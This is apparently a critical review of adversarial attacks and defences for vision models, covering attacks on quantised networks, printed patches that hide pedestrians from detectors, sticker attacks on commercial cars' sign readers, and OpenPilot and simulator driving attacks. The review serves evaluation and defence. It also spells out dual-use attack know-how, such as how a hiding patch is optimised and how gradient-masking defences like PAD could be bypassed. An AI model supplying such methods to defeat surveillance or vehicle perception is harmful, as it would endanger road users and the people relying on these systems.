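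The surrogate attack does about as much damage to full-precision networks as to 8-bit ones, which undercuts Huckelberry and colleagues' claim that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. It removes 47.3 points of accuracy on 8-bit CIFAR-10 and 44.6 on the full-precision version, and with only 1,000 images, chance alone would typically move an accuracy figure by about 1.5 points. On Visual Wake Words, PGD did slightly more damage to the full-precision network. Huckelberry and colleagues base their claim on the fact that the surrogate attack beats the score-based attacks on 8-bit networks and loses to them on full-precision ones. However, that ranking changes because rounding makes the score-based attacks much less effective. Square, for example, removes 82.2 points at full precision but only 5.2 at 8 bits.

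These data fit a simpler explanation, that the attack images exploit weaknesses the quantised and full-precision networks share. The surrogate used to make the images contains no 8-bit rounding, so rounding cannot mask its gradients. Huckelberry and colleagues observe that the CIFAR-10 images transfer equally well to both networks. This supports their more useful point, that quantisation can make a network look safer than it is. A hardware-specific attack would need to do clearly more damage to the quantised network than to the full-precision original.

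The weak attack result on Visual Wake Words does not show that person detection is safer either, because a poor surrogate is a more likely cause. The surrogate reached only about 70% to 72% accuracy, against 85.6% for the target, and the single-step attack did better than PGD, which often means the attack could be improved. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest instead that a two-class task has a simpler boundary, which is harder to cross, but AutoAttack images made for the full-precision network left Costa and Pinto's 8-bit version with 2.2% accuracy.

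The zeros for the Boundary attack are suspicious for the same reason. The attack also failed on the full-precision network, where the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0%. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong, so finding no change at all suggests a fault in the set-up rather than a robust network. The zeros therefore can't support the claim that the surrogate attack is the only effective option when a device reveals only labels.

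### What to record about a quantised network

The phrase "an 8-bit network" leaves out much of what these results depend on. An evaluation should record at least the following:

- Quantisation scheme: the number of bits for weights and for activations, any layers left in full precision, how the converter chose the scales and zero points, and whether rounding was part of training.
- Software: the converter and the runtime, with their versions and settings.
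- Board: the exact model, and whether a separate accelerator ran part of the network.
- Attack: whether the gradients came from the full-precision original, a simulation with rounding or a surrogate, and whether the final images ran on the device or in simulation.
- Baseline: the accuracy of the exact converted file, without an attack, on the same images.

Costa and Pinto state the bit widths, the runtime and the board, and they publish their code. Huckelberry and colleagues name three boards for their query times but not the one used for the accuracy figures, and they do not state the runtime used for the target network or the number of PGD steps. Their tables give two different accuracies for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network without an attack, 84.3% and 85.3%.

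Details of the scheme can change what a result means. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) tested 4-bit networks on noisy and low-contrast pictures, without an attacker. A small vision transformer shrank from 84 to 26 MB and lost 5.6 points on low-contrast images. A ResNet-50 lost only 0.15 points on one kind of noise, but the converter had apparently left most of the network in full precision, so this result is not good evidence that the design tolerates 4-bit weights. Its file shrank only from 98 to 91 MB, when 25 million weights at 4 bits should take about 13 MB. Readers can work this out because the paper lists the file sizes and names the conversion tool and its settings.

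Simulation is often the only practical way to run a long attack, since a slow board may need several hours for 50,000 images. The tester can still run a few hundred of the final images on the board and report how often the board's labels match the simulator's. If the two disagree on 3% of images, a two-point gap between an 8-bit network and its original could come from the simulator alone.

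## Patch defences for person detectors

Anyone can wear a printed patch, whereas the attacks on microcontroller networks changed pixels digitally, which a passer-by cannot do. Defences against such patches have scored well, but mostly in tests where the attacker did not know about the defence. Some are also far too slow for a live camera.

### How a hiding patch is made

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 centimetres square that hides the person holding it from YOLOv2, an earlier version of the YOLO detector. YOLOv2 gives each candidate box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. If the patch lowers that score enough, the detector drops the box.

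Earlier printed attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothing, build and pose, so one patch has to work on many of them. Thys and colleagues kept the detector's weights fixed and adjusted only the patch:

1. Run the detector on ordinary photographs to find the people.
2. Rotate the current patch by up to 20 degrees, randomly change its size, brightness and contrast, add noise, and paste it onto each person.
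3. Run the detector again and record the highest objectness score.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels, change them to lower the loss, and return to step 2.

The random changes in step 2 are a form of EOT. They favour patterns that still work when the wearer turns slightly or the light changes. The loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{obj} + \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv}.$$

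$L_{obj}$ is the score from step 3. $L_{nps}$ adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. $L_{tv}$, the total variation, measures how abruptly the pattern changes from one pixel to the next. A pixel that differs by $a$ from the neighbour below it and by $b$ from the neighbour to its right adds $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ to the total.

A pixel with value 0.2 next to pixels with values 0.5 and 0.6 adds $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$, while a pixel in a flat area adds nothing. Smooth patterns tend to survive printing and a blurry camera better than fine speckle.

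Thys and colleagues pasted their patches digitally into test photographs. With the best patch, the detector found 26% of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise, it found 87%, so covering part of the body accounts for only a small share of the effect. The team also filmed a printed patch, which seemed to work well if the wearer held it in the right place, but they did not count how often it worked. The patch transferred poorly to detectors with a very different design.

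### Kinds of defence

Most defences find the patch and erase it before the image reaches the detector. SAC trains a network to mark which pixels belong to a patch, while NAPGuard and AD-YOLO train a detector to draw boxes around patches. PAD needs no training on patches because it uses Segment Anything, a large general-purpose model that divides images into regions, and looks for a region that does not fit its surroundings.

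A second group relies on properties that patches usually have. LGS looks for abrupt changes between pixels, Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy (dense, unpredictable detail), and Zmask looks for unusually strong signals inside the detector.

Generative defences use a model of what ordinary pictures look like. NutNet trains a small network to reconstruct blocks of ordinary images, then masks the blocks it reconstructs badly. DIFFender uses a diffusion model to locate the patch and paint over it.

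Adversarial training changes the detector itself, and certified defences guarantee that it will find certain objects whatever pattern the patch carries.

### The 2025 benchmark

Developers had tested these defences with different patches, patch sizes and positions. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran 11 of the defences through the same test in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to produce 94 patches, then applied each patch to 1,000 images, making 94,000 in total. Most of the patches hide people from the detector, and a few make it report a person who isn't there.

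The table gives AP for people, at a required overlap of 0.5, for the nine defences without a guarantee. The mean covers all 11 detectors, and the minimum is the worst result for any combination of attack and detector in the main comparison. The AP values without patches come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

| Defence | Mean AP under attack | Minimum AP under attack | AP without patches | Time per image |
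|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 | – |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | 32.1 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 0.83 s |
| AD-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12.2 s |

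The top three defences' averages are within 0.6 points of each other, but NutNet's worst case is about 9 points better than NAPGuard's and 15 better than PAD's. The worst case is more useful to an owner than the average because an attacker can choose the patch.

Even the minimum score in the main table overstates robustness. In the supplement, SAC scores only 4.17 against AdvCloak, a patch optimised to work on bending cloth, so the main table evidently omits that attack. Retraining SAC on the benchmark's more varied patches, without AdvCloak, raised this score to 71.29. SAC's poor performance therefore reflects its original training patches as much as its design.

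The best defence on average can be the wrong choice for a particular detector. NutNet lowered YOLOv7's AP from 65.14 to 63.66 under attack and from 95.58 to 87.20 on pictures without patches.

Zheng and colleagues call this a white-box test because the attacker has the detector's weights. But the attacker designs each patch without taking the defence into account, as in the original SHIELD evaluation. The ranking therefore shows how well each defence works against an attacker who is unaware of it.

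### Why accuracy at locating patches misleads

Some developers had judged their defences by how accurately they located the patch. Zheng and colleagues measured this by comparing the defence's mask with the patch, using the same overlap measure as for detection boxes. NAPGuard was by far the most accurate, but NutNet, which was only average, protected the detectors best.

A mask with a lower overlap score can remove more of the patch. Suppose a patch covers 1,000 pixels. A mask that covers 600 of them and nothing else scores 0.6, but leaves 400 adversarial pixels that may still hide the person. A mask that covers the whole patch plus 1,500 pixels of background scores 0.4, but removes the attack completely. Against T-SEA, one of the stronger attacks, NutNet's overlap was 18% and SAC's was 21%, but AP was 68.03 with NutNet and 48.79 with SAC.

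Larger patches were easier to locate, but AP after the defence was lower than with smaller patches. A likely reason is that erasing a large patch also erases much of the person.

The improvement in AP can also mislead. Zheng and colleagues describe patches that look like pictures of dogs as hard to defend against, because most defences barely raised AP, but these patches are weak attacks. AP was 73.48 with no defence and about 73 with SAC. All six defences in that comparison had a higher AP against one of the dog patches than against the garish patch of Thys and colleagues, so an attacker who only wants to stay hidden should still choose the garish one.

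### Printed patches and small figures

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with an iPhone 16 Pro, producing 540 frames. They varied the light over five levels, the distance from 3 to 9 metres and the angle from −90 to 90 degrees. The attacks weakened with distance and in brighter light. Defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, with AP 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

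Defences that did well in digital tests generally did well in this test too, except for PAD, which several others overtook because it sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them. With 18 frames per patch, the test could not cover every combination of light, distance and angle. It also used separate frames, so it does not show how long a tracker would lose someone.

All the digital images in the benchmark measure 416 by 416 pixels. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD and NAPGuard on high-resolution images in which people appear smaller, which is more like the view from a car. NAPGuard's average precision for detecting patches was 99.46 on the INRIA pedestrian images used in many patch studies, but 43 to 58 on the high-resolution sets. PAD often missed the patch and sometimes masked buildings behind the pedestrians.

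### Adaptive attacks on the nine defences

Zheng and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence. They reused the developers' published adaptive attacks for five defences and designed new attacks for the other four.

| Defence | How the attack adapted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | Developers' attack | Easily bypassed |
| AD-YOLO, NAPGuard | Added the defence's output to the patch's loss | Weakened |
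| PAD | Made the patch resemble its surroundings, without gradients from PAD | Largely unaffected |
| LGS | Made the patch smoother | Bypassed fairly easily |
| Zmask, Jedi | Developers' attacks, which suppress the strong signals or dense detail | Fairly resistant, because the patch lost much of its effect |
| NutNet | Developers' attack | Weakened more than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | Developers' attack | Fairly resistant |

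The explanation for Zmask and Jedi is the most convincing, because the property that makes the patch detectable also seems to make it effective. If so, the attacker has to choose between a strong patch and an inconspicuous one. However, repeating a developer's attack on a defence mainly confirms the developer's result, and Tramèr and colleagues found thirteen defences that their developers had tested too weakly.

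Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance partly to the complexity of Segment Anything, which makes gradients hard to optimise, and DIFFender's resistance to its randomness. Both are familiar causes of gradient masking. According to the supplement to *PAD* (2024), PAD thresholds a map of suspicious areas to produce a binary mask, then removes isolated spots and fills small gaps. These steps would also mask gradients, because a small change to the patch usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

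An attacker could replace these steps with smooth approximations, as in BPDA, or train a small network to imitate PAD's masks and attack that network. The benchmark included neither attack. Its attack on PAD aimed to make the patch blend in. An attacker could instead try to make PAD erase the wearer, which PAD sometimes did by accident in the photographs. The failure of the benchmark's attack is therefore not good evidence that PAD is robust.

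PAD's slowness also makes thorough testing difficult. Optimising one patch over 600 photographs for 100 rounds would mean running PAD 60,000 times, which would take about 22 days at 32 seconds per run. Using an imitation network would avoid most of that delay, so the slowness is less of an obstacle to a determined attacker than to a tester.

### What a certificate assumes

Certified defences rule out adaptive attacks altogether, but only for patches within their threat model. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) masks parts of the image because a detector can find a person safely if the entire patch is covered. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blacks out each side of each line in turn, producing 120 masked images. It then runs an ordinary detector on each one. If at least one masked image hides the whole patch but shows enough of the person,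 the detector can still find that person.

ObjectSeeker then merges duplicate boxes. For each labelled object in a test set, a separate procedure checks whether any patch of a given size could defeat the defence. Certified recall is the share of objects for which none could. With a detector that found 80% of objects in ordinary Pascal VOC pictures, certified recall was 58.9% for patches far from the object, 46.7% for those nearby and 18.0% for those overlapping it, such as a patch on someone's chest. For certification, an object counts as found if the box covers any part of it.

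These figures apply to one square patch covering 1% of the image, or about 55 pixels wide in a 640 by 480 image. The 40-centimetre pattern allowed at the roadside crossing reaches this width when its wearer is about 235 pixels tall, or half the height of the image. When the wearer is closer to the camera, the pattern is larger than the certificate covers. *DetectorGuard* (2021), an earlier certified defence, likewise limits its guarantee to the patch attacks in its threat model.

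Two people walking together could wear two patches, so Xiang and colleagues combined the masks in pairs. The standard 120 masks give 7,260 possible pairs and 295,240 possible groups of three, counting combinations that repeat a mask. Some combinations hide the same area and could be skipped, but the amount of computation still rises steeply.

To keep the two-patch experiment manageable, Xiang and colleagues used 40 masks and 200 images, and checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of patch positions. Certified recall was 5.1% for two overlapping patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. Even this figure may be too high, because they skipped most pairs of positions.

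In a smaller test on YOLOv3 with one T-SEA patch, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP of 69.16 with ObjectSeeker and 87.42 with NutNet. NutNet did better against that patch, but its score could fall sharply against a new one. ObjectSeeker's certified recall would stay the same for any patch of the permitted size.

### Processing time

A camera at ten frames per second leaves 100 milliseconds to process each frame. PAD's 32.1 seconds would span 321 frames, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 450 metres. NutNet, SAC and AD-YOLO appear fast enough, but neither the benchmark paper nor its supplement names the hardware used for timing, so an owner cannot tell how long they would take on an edge board.

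In *AntiStyler* (2026), Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues timed many of the same defences alongside their own. Their supplement does not name the hardware either, but it includes times for an undefended detector on the same set-up. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, took 43 milliseconds alone, 45 with NutNet, 78 with SAC, 4.2 seconds with ObjectSeeker and 55 seconds with PAD. Detection with ObjectSeeker thus took about 97 times as long, as expected given that it runs the detector on 120 masked pictures. Xiang and colleagues reduced ObjectSeeker's time to 40 milliseconds with eight graphics processors and other optimisations, but that is hardly practical for a pole-mounted device at a crossing.

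The same processing step can take several times longer on a small board. *PatchBlock* (2026) reports that its patch defence took 0.326 seconds on a laptop's main processor and 1.384 seconds on that of a Jetson Orin Nano, an Nvidia edge board. It calls this feasible for real-time use, although the Jetson would process less than one frame per second. If NutNet slowed down by the same factor, its 71 milliseconds would become about 0.3 seconds. The roadside sign needs three detections, so it would take at least 0.9 seconds to light, just inside the one-second limit. NutNet may slow down by a different factor, which is a reason to time it on the actual board.

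Xiang and colleagues suggest running a slow defence on only some frames to save computation, but this leaves the other frames unprotected. A robustness result for a live camera should therefore report the AP at the frame rate the product needs, measured on a named device with the detector and the defence running together.

### PBCAT and the missing code

Adversarial training adds no such delay. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that training on patches alone did not help, so they added a faint perturbation of up to 4/255 to the whole picture. They also divided each patch into 64 squares and kept only the half with the largest gradients, where changes affect the detector most.

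The table gives AP for Faster R-CNN against the patch attack of Thys and colleagues and against two patterns that cover a person's clothing.

| Training | Patch | Repeating clothing pattern | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint perturbations only (an earlier method) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Patches and faint perturbations | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
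| PBCAT, with selected squares | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowered AP on ordinary pedestrian photographs only from 96.2 to 95.4. Training took 44 hours on eight Nvidia 3090 GPUs, compared with 34 hours for the earlier method. The attacker can compute exact gradients through the whole detector, so gradient masking is less likely to explain these results than PAD's. But Li and colleagues kept each attack's original settings and did not show whether a longer search would lower the figures. Another table in the paper gives 63.3 instead of 60.2 for what appears to be the same test.

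The PBCAT experiments also left out YOLO detectors, which are common on edge devices, because PBCAT starts from an adversarially trained network and none was available for YOLO. How well PBCAT would work on a small detector remains unknown.

PBCAT's lead over its rivals is harder to judge. Li and colleagues compared it with ten defences that do not use adversarial training, using attacks adapted to each. They found no released code for four of these (AD-YOLO, APE, LGS and PatchZero), so they rebuilt them from the published descriptions. Against the patch attack, the four rebuilt defences averaged an AP of 37.4, almost exactly the AP with no defence, while the six with released code averaged 47.3. The four defences may be weaker, or the rebuilt versions may lack something important, and the comparison cannot show which.

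Three evaluations of LGS used three different programs under that name. The original method smooths suspicious areas. Li and colleagues wrote their own version, Zheng and colleagues replaced the smoothing with the erasing step they used for other defences, and Yankelev and colleagues used a version from the repository of one of Zmask's developers. LGS's AP was 71.58 against unaware attackers in the benchmark and 24.1 against an adaptive attacker in the PBCAT comparison. The attacker's knowledge probably explains much of that gap, but determining how much would require running the same attack on the same code.

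Even when code is released, evaluations can differ because researchers still have to write the adaptive attacks. SAC was easily bypassed in the benchmark, but its AP of 57.1 under the patch attack was the second highest among the ten defences in the PBCAT comparison. Li and colleagues call it the best of the ten, although their table gives Jedi 64.4. NAPGuard averaged 85.81 on Faster R-CNN in the benchmark's main test, where the attack did not account for the defence, but scored 47.0 against the adaptive patch in the PBCAT comparison.

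A team that has to rebuild a defence can check whether its version reproduces the original paper's result under the original attack. Li and colleagues report no such check for the four defences they rebuilt, so the low scores of those versions are weak evidence against the original defences.

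## Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer cars that read road signs with a camera behind the windscreen. Researchers have often shown that printed stickers can hide a sign from a detector, but nearly always with research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these attacks on four commercially available cars, and most had no effect.

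### Rebuilding three attacks

The three attacks are called RP2, SIB and FTE. In earlier tests, each had hidden real signs from detectors other than the one used to design its pattern. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the original researchers. They then tested each attack on the same detector and at the same distances as in its original paper.

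| Attack | Success rate in the original paper | Success rate when rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

Li and colleagues reported no such check for the patch defences they rebuilt. In Wang and colleagues' tests, two attacks came within three points of the published figures, and SIB did much better than its original paper reported. They attribute the differences mainly to settings and photographs they could not match exactly. Their copy of SIB did not closely reproduce the published result, but because it was stronger than the original, a faulty copy is unlikely to explain any failure on a car.

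The check used the original papers' detectors, so it supports the methods but not every printed pattern. The patterns for the cars came from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, including versions newly trained for speed-limit signs.

### Four cars on a rooftop

The cars were 2023 or 2024 models from four of the 15 brands. The paper calls them C1 to C4 because an agreement with the manufacturers keeps the exact models anonymous. C1 reads stop signs, C3 and C4 read 25 mph speed-limit signs, and C2 reads both. The attacker knew nothing about the cars' software, so the patterns had to be designed on the two public detectors. Five sign-reading functions, three attacks and two detectors gave 30 combinations.

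The team tested each combination on sunny afternoons by driving past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Without stickers, the cars displayed the sign every time.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on all three drives. The other two, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 on all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfers between detectors in the original papers.

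These two percentages measure different things, because the older figures generally average success over video frames, mostly on research models, while the new one counts whole drives in real cars. The older figures were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest transfer rate (89.8%) and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it failed on all four cars. RP2 had the lowest rate (18.9%), yet one version of it hid the stop sign from C2 every time.

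Each combination either succeeded on all three drives or failed on all three, so the outcome seems to have depended on the pattern and the car and varied little between drives. Three drives is a small sample, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. But if many of the attacks had been like that, some combinations would have produced one or two successes.

The low speed is a more serious limitation. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The cars therefore had far longer to recognise each sign than they would at normal speed, which made the signs harder to hide. Some of the 28 failed attacks might work at normal speed.

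Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands.

### Spatial memorisation

A car does not need to detect a sign in every frame. C2, C3 and C4 displayed a new speed limit only as they passed the sign, where the limit begins, so they had to store it until then. C2 kept a stop sign on its display until it had passed the sign. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation because the car discards the stored sign based on position rather than after a fixed time.

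In each trial, a stationary car was shown a sign for one or three seconds. The sign was then hidden for 20, 40 or 60 seconds before the car was driven past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign in every trial, even after a one-second view and a 60-second wait. Ordinary trackers typically drop an object within about three seconds.

If a car stores a sign after one clear sighting, a pattern meant to hide the sign has to work throughout the car's approach. Faking a sign is easier because the pattern only has to work once.

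Memorisation may explain many of the failed attacks, but not all of them. C1 retained no signs after 20 seconds, yet all six attacks on it failed. The attacks succeeded only on C2, which does memorise signs. The patterns may not have transferred to the other cars' detectors. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the cars do not output what they detect in each frame.

### From frames to whole signs

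Wang and colleagues propose two formulas to estimate whether an attack would succeed against a car with this kind of memory. Let $d$ be the distance at which the detector normally starts to see the sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the shortest view that the car needs to memorise it. The car then has about

$$m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

chances to memorise the sign. At 25 mph, a car travels about 5.6 metres in half a second. If it can see the sign from 30 metres away and needs half a second to memorise it, it has about five chances.

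Suppose an attack has a probability of $p=0.5$ of working at each of five chances, and the chances are independent. To hide a real sign, it has to work at all five:

$$0.5^5\approx 0.03.$$

To fake a sign, it has to work at least once:

$$1-0.5^5\approx 0.97.$$

A per-frame score of 50% therefore corresponds to a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of faking one. If the car instead required a sign in three out of five frames, like the roadside person detector described earlier, both probabilities would be 50% over one set of five frames.

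In practice, an attack's success rate varies with distance, so researchers measure it in $n$ distance bands. If $f_i$ is the rate in band $i$, the estimates for hiding attacks (SysHA) and appearing attacks (SysAA) are

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{m/n}.$$

Wang and colleagues applied the first formula to outdoor measurements of printed patterns on stop signs. The table gives results for the detector used to design each pattern and averages for six other detectors.

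| Attack | Design detector: frames | Design detector: SysHA | Other detectors: frames | Other detectors: SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack can fail if it is weak at just one range of distances. RP2 hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres, where the car would probably have memorised it.

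RP2's SysHA is higher on the other detectors, even though it fooled them in fewer frames. Applying the formula to the detectors' average rates in each band would give less than 6.6%, but the reported 14.5% is the average of six separate results. RP2 therefore probably fooled one or two detectors at nearly every distance and had little effect on the rest. Results on the cars were similarly uneven. Two of the attacks fooled C2 every time, while the other cars were never fooled.

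System-level scores can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On SIB's design detector, its hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as its appearing attack, but the hiding attack had a SysHA of 45.1%, while the appearing attack had a SysAA of 87.6%.

The percentages depend heavily on $t$, but the car tests showed only that one second is long enough. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. With RP2's measured rates, the formula gives 20% at 35 mph if the car needs one second, but 1% at 25 mph if it needs half a second.

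### When the chances are not independent

The formulas multiply probabilities as if each chance were independent of the others. But the car's camera records the same printed pattern in much the same light throughout the approach, and the car uses the same detector, so a pattern that works at 20 metres is more likely to work at 15.

Suppose the light suits the pattern on half of all drives, when it works at 90% of chances, and is wrong for it on the other half, when it works at 10%. The average is still 50%. Over five chances, however, the probability of hiding the sign is

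$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.9^5+0.1^5\right)\approx 0.30,$$

while the probability of faking one is about 0.70. If the attack always worked throughout a drive or not at all, both figures would be 50%. Dependence of this kind makes hiding easier and faking harder than the formulas suggest. Hiding can never be more likely than faking if the success rates at each chance are the same, because an attack that works every time has also worked at least once.

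The formulas also treat the share of frames in which an attack works as the probability that it stops the car from memorising the sign. At 20 frames per second, half a second contains ten frames, and a car might memorise a sign after one detection or only after several in a row. A tester who records complete approaches can avoid both assumptions by applying a stated memory rule to each recording and counting how often the car would memorise the sign.

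### What a defence gains

The value of a defence therefore depends on what happens after detection. In each row of the table, the attack has five independent chances to succeed, and the defence lowers its success rate at each one by 20 percentage points.

| Attacker's aim | Success at each chance, without and with the defence | Success over the approach, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
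| Hide a sign | 90% and 70% | 59% and 17% |
| Hide a sign | 50% and 30% | 3% and 0.2% |
| Fake a sign | 90% and 70% | over 99.9% and 99.8% |
| Fake a sign | 30% and 10% | 83% and 41% |

The same 20-point gain makes a 42-point difference in two of the rows and almost none in the others. Wang and colleagues, who did not test any defences, note that a defence against hiding only has to work once during the approach, while a defence against faking has to work every time.

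Memory also changes how much a defence's mistakes matter. If the defence erases a genuine sign in some frames, the car may still read it in another, but a false sign created once may stay in memory until the car has passed the sign's apparent location. Evaluations of defences for sign readers should therefore report missed signs and false signs separately.

### OpenPilot on recorded video

A car that displays the wrong sign does not necessarily drive badly. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim et al., 2026) reviews studies in which an attack on a neural network made the vehicle itself misbehave, for example by crashing. It kept 21 of 50 shortlisted papers, excluding others for reasons such as testing only on a dataset or reporting no vehicle failure. The search ended in January 2024 and filtered most papers by venue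 and title, so it probably missed some relevant studies.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) went beyond detection and attacked distance estimation in OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, which uses a neural network to estimate the distance to the car ahead. They altered the pixels showing that car in recorded driving videos and compared the new estimates with those for the original frames. The strongest attack was Auto-PGD, a self-adjusting version of PGD. When the car ahead was within 20 metres, Auto-PGD increased the estimate by an average of 34.45 metres, so a car 15 metres away would appear to be almost 50 metres away.

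The table shows the average error under Auto-PGD with several defences. A negative number means that the car ahead seemed too close.

| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m |
| Reducing the number of colours | 28.87 m | 0.94 m |
| Median blur | 25.57 m | 2.20 m |
| Adversarial training on four attacks | 5.84 m | 1.47 m |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 m | −21.25 m |
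| Restoration with a diffusion model | 4.98 m | −3.77 m |

Randomisation looks good at short range, but it makes a distant car seem about 21 metres too close, which could cause needless braking. The defence itself seems to cause this error, because with faint random noise in place of an attack, the error at that distance was 0.14 metres without randomisation and −24.18 metres with it. The diffusion model took one to two seconds per image, while the simpler filters took about 20 milliseconds.

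These averages can hide errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Chen and colleagues also describe no attack that accounts for the filters or the diffusion model. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated random resizing with an attack that accounted for it.

In the stop-sign half of the experiment, which used YOLOv8, Auto-PGD left average precision at 95.09%, while a single-step attack lowered it to 72.65% and random noise to 70.49%. An iterative attack that does less damage than random noise is a familiar warning sign of a weak attack, so Auto-PGD was probably set up badly for this task. The diffusion model's score of 99.50% against it is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

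The videos were recordings, so a wrong distance estimate could not make the car brake late and change the next frame. To measure the effect on driving, another team would have to connect the distance estimates to the braking controller in a simulator. The team can start from the public code and the two named datasets, but it would also need the OpenPilot version, the exact video segments, the perturbation budgets and the number of attack steps, which the paper does not give.

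### A 13-second test on small robot cars

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, used real but much smaller vehicles, the JetRacer and the Yahboom X3. A camera on each feeds a neural network that picks a point on the road to steer towards. Each run consisted of five seconds of normal driving, which provided a baseline for the same battery charge, lighting and track, followed by eight seconds under attack. They ran each attack ten times, and all the published results come from the Yahboom.

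| Condition | Average change in steering value | Fall in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 0.018 | – |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.274 | none |
| Single-step attack | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| PGD | 0.419 | 68.5% |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 | 75.4% |
| Replaced steering commands | 0.723 | 0.3% |

The projector attack is the most like a fake road sign, because it needs no access to the vehicle. All the others assume the attacker has already broken into the vehicle's software or network. An attacker with that access has little reason to perturb the image, since replacing the steering commands had a larger average effect, though that effect varied greatly between runs.

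The PGD result is difficult to interpret. The frame rate fell because the attack was computed on the vehicle's processor, which made each attacked frame take about 35 times as long to process. The perturbation was also mostly random. Its budget was 1 in the network's normalised units, or roughly 57 of the 255 brightness levels, and it started from a random point within that range. Ten steps of 0.01 could then move each value by only 0.1. The budget is listed as 0.3 in a log excerpt, so another team would not know which value to use.

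The timing, the number of runs and the baseline would be easy to copy. Nguyen and colleagues also name the processors, the network and the main software versions, and promise to release their data and analysis code. Anyone repeating the study would also need the trained weights and the track layout. They should film the vehicle's path from above, because Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether the vehicle left its lane. Nguyen and colleagues left out defences to measure the attacks alone, but a defence could be tested in the same 13 seconds by running each attack with and without it.

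### Complete drives in a simulator

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions affect what it sees next. *AD²* tested two publicly available driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, this way in CARLA, a driving simulator. Both use cameras and laser sensors, but the attacks affected only the cameras. Each system drove a 1,130-metre route through heavy traffic, with 20 camera frames per second.

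The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60, and a car that finishes but hits three vehicles scores 21.6.

One attack imitates the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser.

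| Blurred frames | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.13 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.47 |

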